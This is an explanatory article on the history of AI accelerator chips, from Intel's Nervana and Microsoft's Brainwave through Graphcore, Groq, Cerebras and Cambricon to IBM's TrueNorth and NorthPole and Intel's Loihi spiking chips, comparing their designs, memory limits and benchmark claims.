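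In October 2017 Intel's chief executive was still promising to ship the chip, code-named Lake Crest, by the end of the year (Feldman, 2017, *Intel Will Ship First Neural Network Chip This Year*). The following May, Rao (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence Requires Holistic Approach*, called it a prototype. Intel released it only in small numbers for software development and put off its first commercial training chip, Spring Crest, until 2019.

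Rao also published measurements showing that Lake Crest multiplied large matrices at about 38 trillion operations per second, 96% of its peak, while drawing less than 210 watts. He argued that high peak speeds on other chips meant little if memory could not keep up. That was a fair criticism of the V100, which had reached only 83 of its 125 TFLOPS in Markidis and colleagues' matrix test, but this was still more than twice Lake Crest's speed. TOP500's *Intel Lays Out New Roadmap for AI Portfolio* gives the V100's power as up to 300 watts, so the GPU was probably ahead per watt too, by a factor of about 1.5. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different matrices.

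Rao expected Spring Crest to be three to four times as fast as Lake Crest, or 114 to 152 trillion operations per second, which would have roughly matched the peak speed of Nvidia's V100. Intel launched Spring Crest in late 2019, two and a half years after Nvidia announced the V100. Intel bought the Israeli company Habana Labs for about $2 billion that December and stopped developing Spring Crest at the end of January 2020, without having achieved the hundredfold improvement.

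Flexpoint was partly to blame. According to WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Axes Nervana Just Two Months After Launch*, the format was the main cause of Lake Crest's software problems, and Nervana switched to bfloat16 for Spring Crest to make programming easier. In bfloat16 each number has its own exponent, so software does not have to keep a history of every tensor to predict its range.

Intel's reasons for preferring Habana are less clear. It said that Habana used one design for training and inference, so its engineers would need only one set of software, and it mentioned advice from customers. SiliconANGLE's *Intel dumps its Nervana neural network processors for Habana's AI chips* (2020) suggests speed was a reason. With ResNet-50, one Habana inference chip classified 14,451 images per second, compared with a total of 10,567 for two Nervana inference chips. But Nervana's training chip, Spring Crest,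 had a completely different design from its inference chip, so this result is not evidence about training. WikiChip Fuse thought Spring Crest was the better training design on paper, especially for large groups of chips, and suspected that a big customer such as Facebook had preferred Habana. Nobody had published independent tests of either company's training chip.

### What Intel sells in 2026

Habana's training chip, Gaudi, reached its third generation in 2024 but sold poorly. In January of that year Intel spoke of more than $2 billion in possible deals. In April it forecast only $500 million in sales, and in October it abandoned that forecast. Nvidia's data-centre sales in roughly the same period were about $115 billion. Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, blamed the change from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and "software ease of use", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Intel says it will miss its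 AI goals with Gaudi 3*. Intel had also not secured enough manufacturing capacity to fill the billion dollars' worth of prospective orders that Gelsinger advertised in 2023, according to two sources in Reuters' *A year on, Intel's touted AI-chip deals have fallen short* (2024).

Fortune's *Intel's AI dreams slip further out of reach* (2025) reported that Intel then cancelled Falcon Shores, the planned successor to Gaudi 3, and kept it as an internal test chip. *Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap* (Peddie, 2026) found that Intel was still selling Gaudi 3 in October 2026 but had moved its plans to GPUs. Intel is now designing its own GPUs for AI, a decade after it bought Nervana to compete with them.

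The first of them, the D-series, is for inference. Intel gives its peak speed as 1.3 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, at 350 watts. Each of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs reaches 17.5 petaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products*. Intel is competing on cost and memory capacity rather than speed. The card uses LPDDR5X, a low-power memory also common in phones and laptops, and fits into air-cooled servers. *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026) lists 160 GB for Intel's own card and up to 480 GB for partner-built cards.

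This memory delivers 1.5 terabytes per second, so the chip has to do about 430 multiply-accumulates per byte to stay fully busy. Intel's partnership with the start-up SambaNova makes sense given this ratio. A language model reads a prompt all at once, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens uses each weight 1,000 times. It then writes its answer one token at a time and needs all the active weights again for each token. *Intel and SambaNova split inference workloads* (Peddie, 2026) describes a system shown in November in which Intel's GPUs process the prompts and SambaNova's chips generate the answers.

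The D-series also supports microscaling formats, which closely resemble Flexpoint but share a scaling factor among 32 neighbouring numbers instead of a whole tensor. An unusually large number therefore reduces the precision of only 31 others, and software can choose the factor from the numbers themselves instead of predicting it.

### Project Brainwave

Microsoft used FPGAs instead of designing its own chip. It had already installed them across its data centres, where they handled Bing searches, Skype translations and network traffic, according to *Microsoft Takes FPGA-Powered Deep Learning to the Next Level* (Feldman, 2017). In August 2017 Microsoft presented Project Brainwave, which configured these FPGAs to run neural networks.

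Microsoft designed Brainwave to answer each request as soon as it arrived, without waiting to fill a batch. It therefore "pinned" a neural network's weights in the FPGA's own memory, where they stayed between requests. An FPGA contains thousands of small memory blocks spread among its arithmetic circuits, which can read all the blocks at the same time. If a neural network was too big for one FPGA, Brainwave divided it among several, which passed intermediate results over the data-centre network without involving a CPU.

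Burger (2017), in *Microsoft unveils Project Brainwave for real-time AI*, reports 39.5 TFLOPS on a large GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, with each request taking less than a millisecond. The system used Intel's new Stratix 10 FPGA and Microsoft's own 8-bit floating-point format. Such a network uses each weight in only one multiply-accumulate per step. Reading the weights from external memory at this speed would have required about 20 terabytes per second, even at one byte per weight. The V100's memory delivered 0.9 terabytes per second. With two-byte weights, that would have limited the V100 to about 0.9 TFLOPS on single requests, less than 1% of its peak.

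Even without batching, Brainwave was more than ten times as fast as Google's first TPU had been on its two LSTMs, although Brainwave ran a different network on a chip made with a newer manufacturing process. Burger complained that chip designers liked to show off results on convolutional networks and large batches because high speeds are easy to reach with them. The complaint was fair, since Google made little use of convolutional networks.

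Rewiring also let Microsoft choose its number format after Intel had made the chip, and Burger said that his team could usually add a new research idea to the hardware within a few weeks. Google's first TPU had taken 15 months. The drawback was a slow clock. Burger's figure of more than 130,000 operations per cycle implies about 300 million cycles per second at 39.5 TFLOPS, which is less than half the first TPU's rate and about a fifth of the V100's. The V100's peak speed, which is more relevant for large batches because memory matters less there, was three times what Brainwave had achieved.

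*Serving DNNs in Real Time at Datacenter Scale with Project Brainwave* (2018) describes Brainwave as Microsoft's main system for real-time AI, in use in Bing and in Azure, its cloud service. Language models then became too large for it. A Stratix 10 has roughly 30 megabytes of on-chip memory, enough for 30 million one-byte weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 has 175 billion weights, so holding them all in on-chip memory would take nearly 6,000 FPGAs. Microsoft came to rely on GPUs for such models and later designed AI chips with fixed circuits, Maia 100 in 2023 and Maia 200 in January 2026.

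### Neural engines in phones

In September 2017 Huawei and Apple announced, ten days apart, phone chips with a section for neural networks. Huawei's Kirin 970 had what the company called a neural processing unit, with a peak of 1.92 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. Apple's A11, the chip in the iPhone 8 and iPhone X, had a "neural engine" that did 600 billion operations per second. Both were far slower than that year's data-centre chips, but they shared a battery of about 10 watt-hours with the rest of the phone, and a processor drawing 3 watts would empty it in little more than three hours.

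A phone can save energy on a calculation by sending the data to a server, but then its radio uses energy and the phone has to wait for the network. The delay matters most for software that processes live video from the camera. At 30 frames per second, the phone has 33 milliseconds for each frame, and a round trip over a mobile network can take longer. The phone also cannot reach a server without reception, and many users do not want to upload pictures of their faces.

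Apple first used its neural engine for Face ID, which unlocks the iPhone X by recognising its owner, and Animoji, cartoon faces that copy the user's expressions. Huawei's Mate 10, the first phone with the Kirin 970, used the chip's neural unit to recognise what the camera was pointing at and adjust the settings, and to translate text offline. Huawei said the chip could classify about 2,000 pictures a minute and claimed the unit was up to 50 times as energy-efficient as the chip's CPU cores. As with Google's first comparison, much of this advantage comes from using a CPU as the baseline.

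App developers could not use Apple's first neural engine, in the A11. Apple gave them access a year later with the A12, whose neural engine did 5 trillion operations per second. The A17 Pro of 2023 did 35 trillion, nearly 60 times as many as the A11, though probably on numbers with fewer bits. Apple, Huawei, Samsung, Qualcomm and Google all build AI accelerators into their phone chips today, and Intel and AMD build them into laptop processors. Phone accelerators were among the least commercially risky AI chips of 2017 because nobody had to buy them separately. Apple and Huawei could add them to chips they were already making and write the first software themselves.

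The units remain best at small networks. A language model with 3 billion 4-bit weights takes up 1.5 GB, and the phone has to read all of it from memory for each new token. The speed of the memory therefore limits how fast the model can generate text, however fast the neural engine is. In 2025 Apple also put matrix units into the GPU cores of its A19 chips, as Nvidia had done with the V100.

### Graphcore

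Huawei and Apple could use their chips in their own phones, and Microsoft could use its FPGAs in its own services, but the start-ups had to persuade others to change hardware. Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded Graphcore in Bristol in 2016. The company announced its first chip, which it called an intelligence processing unit, or IPU, in July 2017, and the chip became available in 2018.

The IPU has 1,216 small cores, each with 256 KiB of memory beside it, or 304 MiB in all. It has no large shared memory and none of the DRAM that surrounds a GPU. Each core can run its own program on its own data, whereas a GPU is efficient only when large groups of threads do the same thing. In each round of work, the cores calculate using only their own memory, wait for the slowest to finish, and then exchange results. A core switches between six threads, so it can work on one while another waits for data.

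The chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers was 125 TFLOPS, the same as the V100's. But its local memories together delivered about 45 terabytes per second, 50 times as much as the V100's external memory. A fully connected layer could therefore keep the arithmetic units busy with batches of only about three examples, compared with 140 on the V100. The design also suited networks with irregular structures, in which neighbouring data must be processed differently.

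Like Brainwave, however, the IPU depended on networks staying small. The first chip's 304 MiB of memory could hold at most 159 million 16-bit weights and nothing else, and training also has to store the outputs of every layer. Google's larger version of BERT, published in 2018, had 340 million weights. Graphcore's second chip, in 2020, had about 900 megabytes, but GPT-3, which appeared the same year, needed 350 gigabytes for its weights alone. Holding them would take about 390 of the new IPUs, or five of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs. Programs could keep data in DRAM outside the IPU, but access to it was slower, and fast access was the main reason to buy an IPU.

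Investors valued Graphcore at $1.7 billion in December 2018 and $2.8 billion two years later. In 2022 it had revenue of $2.7 million and lost $205 million. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, bought it in July 2024 for around $500 million. Graphcore continued as a subsidiary and began hiring again within months. In October 2025 it announced plans to invest up to £1 billion in India over ten years.

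Graphcore certainly lacked customers, which is one of the two common explanations for such start-ups' failures. The other, a lack of software, is weaker in its case, because it had announced its own programming system, Poplar, in 2016, before it had a chip, and later supported TensorFlow and PyTorch, the most widely used frameworks. Its software surely demanded more work from users than CUDA, on which most of their programs already ran, but better software would not have made a large language model fit on the chip.

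### Groq, Cerebras and Cambricon

Groq is a useful test of this explanation because its first chip had even less memory than Graphcore's, about 230 megabytes, and also had no external DRAM. Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first TPU, founded the company in 2016. Groq's compiler schedules in advance what every part of the chip will do in every clock cycle, and the schedule can cover many chips. In early 2024 Groq used 576 chips to run Llama 2, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. This was a very large amount of hardware for one model, but it generated text several times faster than typical GPU services because all the weights were in fast memory.

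So a company could succeed with small on-chip memories. By 2024 Groq had a large market for running language models quickly, which had hardly existed when Graphcore was looking for buyers. Groq also mostly sold access to popular models through its own cloud service, so its customers never had to program the chip and its engineers only had to adapt a few models. Graphcore had to support whatever its customers wanted to train. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology, reportedly for $20 billion, and hired Ross and other leading staff. Groq continued as a separate company, and in March 2026 Nvidia presented a cabinet of Groq-designed chips to work alongside its Vera Rubin GPUs.

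Cerebras, another Californian company from the same period, tackled the memory problem by making a very large chip. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer, a disc 30 centimetres across, into dozens or hundreds of chips. Cerebras keeps nearly the whole wafer as one chip and routes data around the defects. Its first product, released in 2019, had 400,000 cores and 18 gigabytes of on-chip memory, about 60 times as much as Graphcore's IPU. Its third, released in 2024, had 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes, enough for 22 billion 16-bit weights.

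For years Cerebras sold mainly to laboratories and a few companies. In the first half of 2024, a single customer, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, still accounted for 87% of its revenue. That August it opened an inference service like Groq's, and in January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from it through 2028, in a deal reportedly worth more than $10 billion. Start-ups that did well and those that did badly had both been short of customers, but Cerebras survived on one large buyer until demand for fast text generation grew.

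Two brothers, Chen Yunji and Chen Tianshi, who had helped to design the academic accelerators DianNao and DaDianNao, founded Cambricon in Beijing in 2016. It supplied the design of the neural processing unit in Huawei's Kirin 970, and Huawei soon provided almost all of its revenue. When Huawei switched to its own design in 2019, Cambricon lost most of that business and turned to data-centre chips, where it lost money for years. In December 2022 the US government put Cambricon on a trade blacklist, which cut it off from the best foreign chip factories.

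Other US rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, and the Chinese government pressed companies to buy from domestic suppliers. In the first half of 2025 Cambricon's revenue was 2.88 billion yuan (about $400 million), more than 40 times its revenue in the same period of 2024, and it made a profit of about 1 billion yuan. Its chips still could not run CUDA programs directly, but many of its customers could no longer count on being able to buy Nvidia's.

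## IBM's TrueNorth: a million spiking neurons on one chip

Graphcore and Groq put memory right beside their arithmetic circuits so that weights did not have to come from DRAM. IBM had done the same several years earlier in TrueNorth, but its designers modelled the chip on the brain instead of building it around matrix multiplication. Their field, neuromorphic engineering, goes back to Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology. He coined the name in the 1980s for systems that follow the organising principles of the nervous system, according to *Sparse Coding Using the Locally Competitive Algorithm on the TrueNorth Neurosynaptic System*. The brain appealed as a model because it runs on about 20 watts. Mead built analogue circuits, whose continuously varying voltages imitate those in nerve cells. IBM used digital circuits and copied the brain's organisation, in which many small units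 with their own memory exchange brief pulses.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for the work through a programme called SyNAPSE, with a target of a million neurons. IBM received its first $4.9 million in November 2008. According to *A New Computer Chip Functions Like a Brain, IBM Says* (Markoff, 2014), DARPA wanted to automate some drone surveillance, because it had more video than people could watch, and to give neuroscientists a tool for testing theories about the brain. IBM's researchers spent about two years studying neuroscience, especially the macaque brain, and running simulations on supercomputers. In 2010 they began building two prototype chips with 256 neurons each, about as many as a worm has (EDACafe, 2019). Networks on these chips could play Pong, recognise handwritten digits and drive a simulated car.

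### A neuron that adds up pulses

A neuron in an ordinary network outputs a number, such as 0.7, every time the network runs. A spiking neuron either sends a pulse or stays silent, and it keeps a running total of what it has received. IEEE Circuits and Systems Magazine (2022) lists five operations in TrueNorth's version. At every tick of the clock, the neuron adds the weights of all inputs on which a pulse has arrived. It then applies the leak, a fixed amount that usually pulls the total down, and compares the result with a threshold. If the total has reached the threshold, the neuron sends a pulse and resets. The first two operations amount to

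$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \sum_i x_i w_i + L$$

where *V* is the running total, *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if input *i* has a pulse and 0 if it does not, *w<sub>i</sub>* is that input's weight, and *L* is the leak.

Suppose a neuron has three inputs, A, B and C, with weights 3, 2 and −2. The leak is −1, the threshold is 5, and the total starts at 0.

| Tick | Pulses arriving | Calculation | Result |
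|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 + 3 − 1 = 2 | silent |
| 2 | none | 2 − 1 = 1 | silent |
| 3 | A and C | 1 + 3 − 2 − 1 = 1 | silent |
| 4 | A and B | 1 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 5 | pulse, total returns to 0 |
| 5 | B | 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 | silent |

At tick 4 the neuron reaches its threshold only because 1 was left over from earlier ticks, so its output depends on when pulses arrive as well as on which inputs receive them.

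*Spiking Networks Architecture*, a University of Utah lecture, gives two reasons why this way of computing can save energy. Each *x<sub>i</sub>* is 0 or 1, so the neuron only has to add, not multiply. Communication also uses energy only when there is a pulse to send. By contrast, Google's first TPU could not skip multiplications by zero, so an inactive neuron took as much work as an active one.

### The chip of 2014

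IBM presented TrueNorth in the journal *Science* on 7 August 2014. Dharmendra Modha, who had founded the project at IBM ten years earlier, announced in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (2014) that the chip met DARPA's target.

The chip has 4,096 cores with 256 neurons each, for a total of 1,048,576 neurons. Each core has 256 input lines, which cross its neurons in a grid. Each of the 65,536 crossing points is a synapse, a connection that software can switch on or off. The chip has 268 million synapses, which IBM counts as 256 million in binary units. A pulse on an input line reaches every neuron on the core whose synapse on that line is on, so one pulse can reach up to 256 neurons. According to *Adaptive Extreme Edge Computing for Wearable Devices*, each core has 13 kilobytes of memory for its synapses, the state of its neurons and the destinations of their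 pulses.

To fit so much onto one chip, the designers accepted severe restrictions. Each synapse stores a single bit. Its strength is one of four values set for the receiving neuron, selected by the type of the input line. Each neuron can send its pulses to only one input line on one core.

TrueNorth has 5.4 billion transistors but used only about 70 milliwatts, whereas Markoff reported that contemporary Intel processors used 35 to 140 watts. The chip is slow, since its neurons normally update only 1,000 times a second.

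IBM gave the chip's efficiency as 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, where one operation means that a pulse passes through one synapse. At 70 milliwatts, this is 3.2 billion operations per second. The rate would have been 268 billion if every synapse had handled a pulse at every tick, so only about one synapse in 80 was active at a time. Each operation took about 22 picojoules, while the first TPU, also a 28-nanometre chip, needed about 1.6 picojoules per multiply-accumulate at its peak speed and rated power. TrueNorth saved energy because the other 79 synapses in 80 were idle, which helps only if a network can do useful work while most of its neurons are silent.

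### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, doubted that TrueNorth could do such work. In an email to journalists, which Markoff quotes, he called the chip "very limited in many ways". IBM had demonstrated it by detecting pedestrians and cars in video, a task that LeCun said "won't impress anyone in computer vision or machine learning". *BayesianSpikeFusion* reports that the chip used only 63 milliwatts to process pictures of 400 × 240 pixels at 30 frames per second, but the demonstration did not show how accurate it would be on the tests that other researchers used. LeCun thought special chips for neural networks might well be useful, but he objected to this design. He repeated in a 2015 talk that spiking approaches had not done well on standard datasets, according to *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry* (2015).

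The convolutional networks that did best on such datasets usually had 32-bit weights and outputs. TrueNorth's neurons had one-bit outputs, few possible weights and at most 256 inputs each. IBM had written the chip's specification in 2011, a year before AlexNet made convolutional networks dominant. In 2019, *REMODEL* still described running convolutional networks as one of the major challenges that spiking chips had faced.

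Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, defended TrueNorth by comparing it to the first transistor. He expected it to need many generations before it could compete, but thought its successors would fit into mobile phones, which GPUs never would. *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry* objected that LeCun himself had worked on convolutional networks for two decades before they beat any benchmark. That is a reason for patience with an unproven idea, but it understates LeCun's early results. His networks were reading handwritten zip codes in the early 1990s, and spiking chips had produced nothing comparable by 2014. Apple and Huawei did put neural network hardware in phones in 2017, but they built it to run conventional networks.

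### How IBM fitted convolutional networks onto the chip

IBM's best answer to LeCun came two years later, in *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*. Esser, Merolla and colleagues (2016) trained convolutional networks within TrueNorth's restrictions from the start, instead of training ordinary ones and converting them afterwards.

Esser and colleagues first simplified the neuron. They set its threshold to 1, reset its total to 0 after every pulse, and kept the total from falling below 0. Every neuron then starts each tick at 0 and sends a pulse if the current inputs and the leak add up to at least 1. With nothing carried over, the leftover that triggered the pulse in the example above could not exist. They had also considered representing finer values by the number of pulses over several ticks, but single pulses gave the best accuracy for a given amount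 of energy. The networks with which they answered LeCun therefore made no use of timing and were in effect conventional networks with one-bit outputs.

One-bit outputs cause trouble in training. The backward pass, known as backpropagation, needs to know how much a neuron's output changes when its input changes slightly. For a neuron that jumps from 0 to 1, the answer is nothing at all, except exactly at the jump. Esser and colleagues replaced the true slope with an invented one:

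$$\text{slope} = \max(0,\ 1-|r|)$$

Here *r* is the neuron's weighted sum after normalisation, and the neuron sends a pulse if *r* is 0 or more. At *r* = −0.2 the neuron sends no pulse, but training treats its slope as 0.8 because a small change in the weights could make it send one. At *r* = 3 the slope is 0, so training does not change the neuron's weights.

The weights could only be −1, 0 or 1, so small corrections would have been lost in rounding. To preserve them, each weight has a hidden high-precision value between −1 and 1, which Esser (2016) calls a "shadow" weight in a blog post. Training adjusts the hidden value, while the network calculates with the rounded one. The 32-bit master copy that Baidu and Nvidia described the following year is similar. Suppose a weight is 0, its hidden value is 0.55, and each training step adds 0.02. After three steps the hidden value is 0.61, which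 is above the switching point of 0.6, so the weight becomes 1. It returns to 0 only if the hidden value falls to 0.4. Without this gap between the switching points, a weight near the boundary could flip back and forth at almost every step.

A single synapse on the chip cannot represent all three weights of −1, 0 and 1, so every signal arrives on two input lines, one with strength +1 and the other with −1. Switching on the first synapse, the second or neither gives a weight of 1, −1 or 0. This halves the number of different inputs per neuron from 256 to 128, but a filter covering 3 × 3 positions and 64 features would need 576. Esser and colleagues therefore divided the features into groups of eight, which need only 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 inputs. To mix information from different groups, they placed other layers between these, each combining up to 128 features at a single position. Because a TrueNorth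 neuron can reach only one core, they also had to copy any neuron whose output several cores needed.

TrueNorth's neurons communicate in pulses, so the first layer converts the colour values of each picture into channels of ones and zeros. The one-chip networks use up to 16 channels, and the larger networks use more. The first layer's filters are learned along with the rest of the network. All training took place on conventional GPUs, and software then transferred the weights to TrueNorth.

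### Eight datasets

Esser and colleagues tested TrueNorth on five sets of images, all reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, and three tasks with recorded speech. In the table, "best other method" is the best published result achieved without adding altered copies to the training data. For the logos, IBM instead compared TrueNorth with an unpublished network of its own. The last two columns refer to the one-chip networks.

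| Dataset | What the network recognises | Best other method | Largest TrueNorth network | One chip | Inputs per second | Milliwatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | objects, 10 classes | 91.73% | 89.32% | 83.41% | 1,249 | 204 |
| CIFAR-100 | objects, 100 classes | 65.43% | 65.48% | 55.64% | 1,526 | 208 |
| SVHN | house numbers | 98.08% | 97.46% | 96.66% | 2,526 | 257 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 99.46% | 97.21% | 96.50% | 1,615 | 201 |
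| Flickr-Logos32 | company logos | 93.70% | 90.39% | 85.70% | 1,775 | 172 |
| VAD | whether someone is speaking | 95.00% | 97.00% | 95.42% | 1,539 | 26 |
| TIMIT, classification | speech sounds, boundaries given | 83.30% | 81.96% | 79.16% | 2,610 | 143 |
| TIMIT, frames | speech sounds, boundaries not given | 72.10% | 73.46% | 71.17% | 2,107 | 166 |

The paper's abstract reports accuracy close to the state of the art and speeds of 1,200 to 2,600 frames per second at 25 to 275 milliwatts. For most of the datasets, the accuracy figures come from different networks than the speed and power figures. The most accurate networks usually needed several chips, almost eight for CIFAR-10, and IBM ran them only in simulation because it could not yet connect the chips. The speed and power figures come from single chips. On CIFAR-10, a single chip made twice as many mistakes as the best other method, and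 on traffic signs it made more than six times as many. A single chip did better than the best conventional result only in detecting speech.

The chip was still efficient, classifying 6,100 pictures per joule even on CIFAR-10, its least efficient case. Esser and colleagues excluded the energy used to run the camera, convert pictures into pulses and transfer data to the chip, because it depends on the application.

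*Understanding the Design of IBM Neurosynaptic System and Its Tradeoffs*, a study from outside IBM that Cheng, Wen and colleagues presented at the 2017 DATE conference on chip design, compares similar convolutional networks running on TrueNorth, a GPU and an FPGA. The GPU processed the most pictures per second, but TrueNorth used the least energy per picture, processing more than 6,000 per joule. IBM's abstract gives the same figure, so the study is more useful for its ranking of the three chips than as a separate measurement.

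Cheng and colleagues also examined an earlier way to compensate for TrueNorth's coarse weights, which was to run several copies of a network and average them. A weight of 0.3, for example, could be 1 in three of ten copies and 0 in the other seven. The copies take up many cores, and the random differences between them reduce accuracy. Cheng and colleagues trained networks so that their copies differed less, which raised accuracy on handwritten digits by up to 2.74%.

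In the June 2017 IEEE Spectrum article *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity*, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said that TrueNorth's energy advantage disappeared once accuracy was taken into account. He worked for a competitor, and the article gives no measurements to support him, but IBM's own results show that going from 83% to 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 took 7.8 times as many cores. If power rises in proportion, the larger network would draw about 1.6 watts and classify fewer than 800 pictures per joule, even before counting the links between chips. It would still make more mistakes than the best conventional network.

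TrueNorth needs a separate neuron for every position where a filter is applied, so larger pictures take up more chips. On a GPU they mainly take longer, because it applies the same filter at one position after another. The networks in the ImageNet competition typically used pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, 49 times as many pixels as in Esser and colleagues' tests. In 2016 TrueNorth could run only small convolutional networks, with some loss of accuracy, but LeCun had been wrong if he thought it could not run them at all.

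### Users without a market

By September 2016, according to Esser, more than 130 people at over 40 institutions had the new training software. Steve Furber, who led SpiNNaker, a rival neuromorphic project in Manchester, told IEEE Spectrum that all neuromorphic systems had small groups of specialist users, and that nobody had found a high-volume application in which the systems beat the alternatives. Brian Van Essen of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had neural networks running on TrueNorth, but said that choosing the right network and transferring it to the chip was still "a challenge".

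TrueNorth did best with sensors whose output resembled pulses, such as event cameras. An event camera reports only changes in brightness at each pixel, so it produces little data when nothing moves. *Application of Event Cameras and Neuromorphic Computing to VSLAM* describes a 2017 system that combined such a camera with TrueNorth and recognised ten hand gestures with 96.5% accuracy. It took a tenth of a second and used 0.18 watts. TrueNorth could not learn new gestures by itself, because it had no way to adjust its weights. Intel made such learning the main feature of its own spiking chip, Loihi.

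The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the largest TrueNorth system, Blue Raven, in 2018. Data Center Dynamics' *US Air Force, IBM unveil world's largest neuromorphic digital synaptic supercomputer* reports that it had 64 million neurons and used 40 watts. Sixty-four chips at 70 milliwatts each would use only 4.5 watts, so the rest of the machine probably used most of the power, and a more efficient chip would have saved little power.

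### NorthPole gives up spikes

IBM introduced TrueNorth's successor, NorthPole, in October 2023. It kept the memory beside the computing circuits but replaced the spiking neurons with arithmetic on 8-, 4- or 2-bit integers. *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time* (Akopyan, 2024) describes the chip as "inspired by the brain and optimized for silicon". Modha later said that mathematics had guided the design more than neuroscience had.

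NorthPole has 256 cores, 224 megabytes of on-chip memory and no external memory, and it draws about 74 watts, according to *NorthPole*, a summary of its specifications. In *Science*, IBM reported that NorthPole, running the image network ResNet-50, processed 25 times as many pictures per joule as a GPU made with a comparable 12-nanometre process, with a response time 22 times shorter. TweakTown's *IBM unveils NorthPole AI chip is 4000x faster than TrueNorth* turned the second figure into a claim that NorthPole was 22 times faster than anything else in the industry. But Nvidia's V100, which used the 12-nanometre process, was six years old by then. Comparing chips made with the same process is a fair way to judge a design, but it does not show which current product is faster.

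NorthPole is about 4,000 times faster than TrueNorth, but it draws roughly 1,000 times TrueNorth's 70 milliwatts. Speed per watt therefore rose only about fourfold, and the newer manufacturing process probably accounts for part of that. The main gain was that NorthPole could run networks such as ResNet-50, a standard network for full-sized photographs, which was far beyond the capacity of a single TrueNorth.

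In November 2025 IBM extended the design to language models. Modha describes a research prototype with 288 NorthPole cards in 18 servers, which draws 30 kilowatts and needs no liquid cooling. It runs three copies of an IBM model with 8 billion weights, and each of 28 simultaneous users gets a new token every 2.8 milliseconds. The system's memory bandwidth is 3.7 million gigabytes per second, or about 12,800 per card, compared with 900 for the V100. With 4-bit weights, a batch of about eight examples keeps a card's arithmetic circuits busy.

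Like Graphcore's chip, NorthPole has too little memory for very large models. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up 500 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill more than 2,200 cards. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues argue in *A Scalable NorthPole System* (2025) that specialised models with a tenth or a hundredth as many parameters would serve many businesses better. They may be right, but conventional accelerators can run small models too, so NorthPole can compete only on speed and energy use.

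As of late 2026, IBM has not put NorthPole on general sale. It instead sells a different AI accelerator, Spyre, which it released in late 2025 for its own mainframes and servers, as AIwire's *IBM Introduces the Spyre Accelerator for Commercial Availability* (2025) reports. NorthPole's known outside users are mostly in defence research, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested the chip in flight in 2026. Modha (2026), in *The Long Arc*, puts US defence funding for the whole project at more than $225 million since 2008. In August 2026 he announced that he was running a start-up but did not say what it does.

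## Intel's Loihi: a spiking chip that learns

IBM had to train TrueNorth's networks on GPUs because the chip could not change its own weights. On 25 September 2017 Intel announced Loihi, a spiking chip that could adjust its own weights. Intel named it after an undersea volcano off Hawaii and developed it separately from the conventional training chip that its Nervana group was still promising for that year. *Intel's New Self-Learning Chip Promises to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence* (Mayberry, 2017) gave heart monitoring as an example use. A device would record a person's heartbeat after jogging, after a meal and before bed, learn what is normal for that person, and report anything unusual. It would have to learn from a single stream of data as it arrived, often without a data centre.

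### A chip without a global clock

Loihi has 131,072 neurons in 128 cores on 60 square millimetres of silicon, according to WikiChip's *Loihi*. That is an eighth as many neurons as TrueNorth, but their connections are far more flexible. A TrueNorth neuron could send pulses to only one input line on one core, whereas a Loihi neuron can reach up to 2,000 others. Each connection can have its own weight of up to 9 bits and its own delay of up to 63 time steps.

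Loihi can hold the 130 million synapses Intel cites only if each takes up a single bit. Each core has 128 kilobytes of memory for its synapses, which comes to 134 million bits for the whole chip. With 8-bit weights there is room for about 17 million synapses, unless several share a weight.

In most chips a clock signal reaches every circuit up to billions of times per second, using power even where there is nothing to calculate. Loihi's neuron cores have no global clock, and each circuit starts working when data arrive. The neurons still need a common measure of time, because the timing of pulses carries information, so the cores move through time steps together. In each step, every core updates its neurons and sends out their pulses. The cores then exchange messages confirming that all pulses have arrived before they start the next step. The length of a step depends on the message traffic,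 although users often slow the chip down to one step per millisecond to match real-time events.

### A thousand times better than what?

Mayberry said Loihi was "up to 1,000 times" more energy-efficient than the "general purpose computing required for typical training systems", but he did not name a processor, network or task. Feldman (2017) noted the next day in *Intel Takes Aim at AI with New Neuromorphic Chip* that Intel had not released any benchmarks. According to WikiChip, Intel at first tested the design on FPGAs and received the first chips in late November, two months after the announcement. If so, the factor of 1,000 was an estimate.

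Mayberry also claimed a millionfold improvement over "other typical spiking neural nets" in the number of operations needed to learn to recognise handwritten digits with a given accuracy. That figure is little help in comparing Loihi with conventional networks, and Mayberry said only that Loihi used far fewer resources than they did.

### How a synapse learns

Every core has a learning engine, which adjusts weights while the network is running. A presentation by Mike Davies, who directed Intel's neuromorphic laboratory, describes how it works. The chip keeps traces for the neurons on both sides of a synapse. These are numbers that jump with every pulse and then fade. A fast trace falls to 37% of its value in 20 time steps and a slow one in 200. From time to time, the learning engine reads the traces and changes the weight according to a rule the user has programmed.

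One such rule imitates a process that neuroscientists have observed in living synapses. It strengthens a connection if the sending neuron pulses shortly before the receiving one, since the first pulse may have helped to cause the second, and weakens it if the order is reversed:

$$\text{change in weight} = \tfrac{1}{16}\,(x_1 y_0 - y_1 x_0)$$

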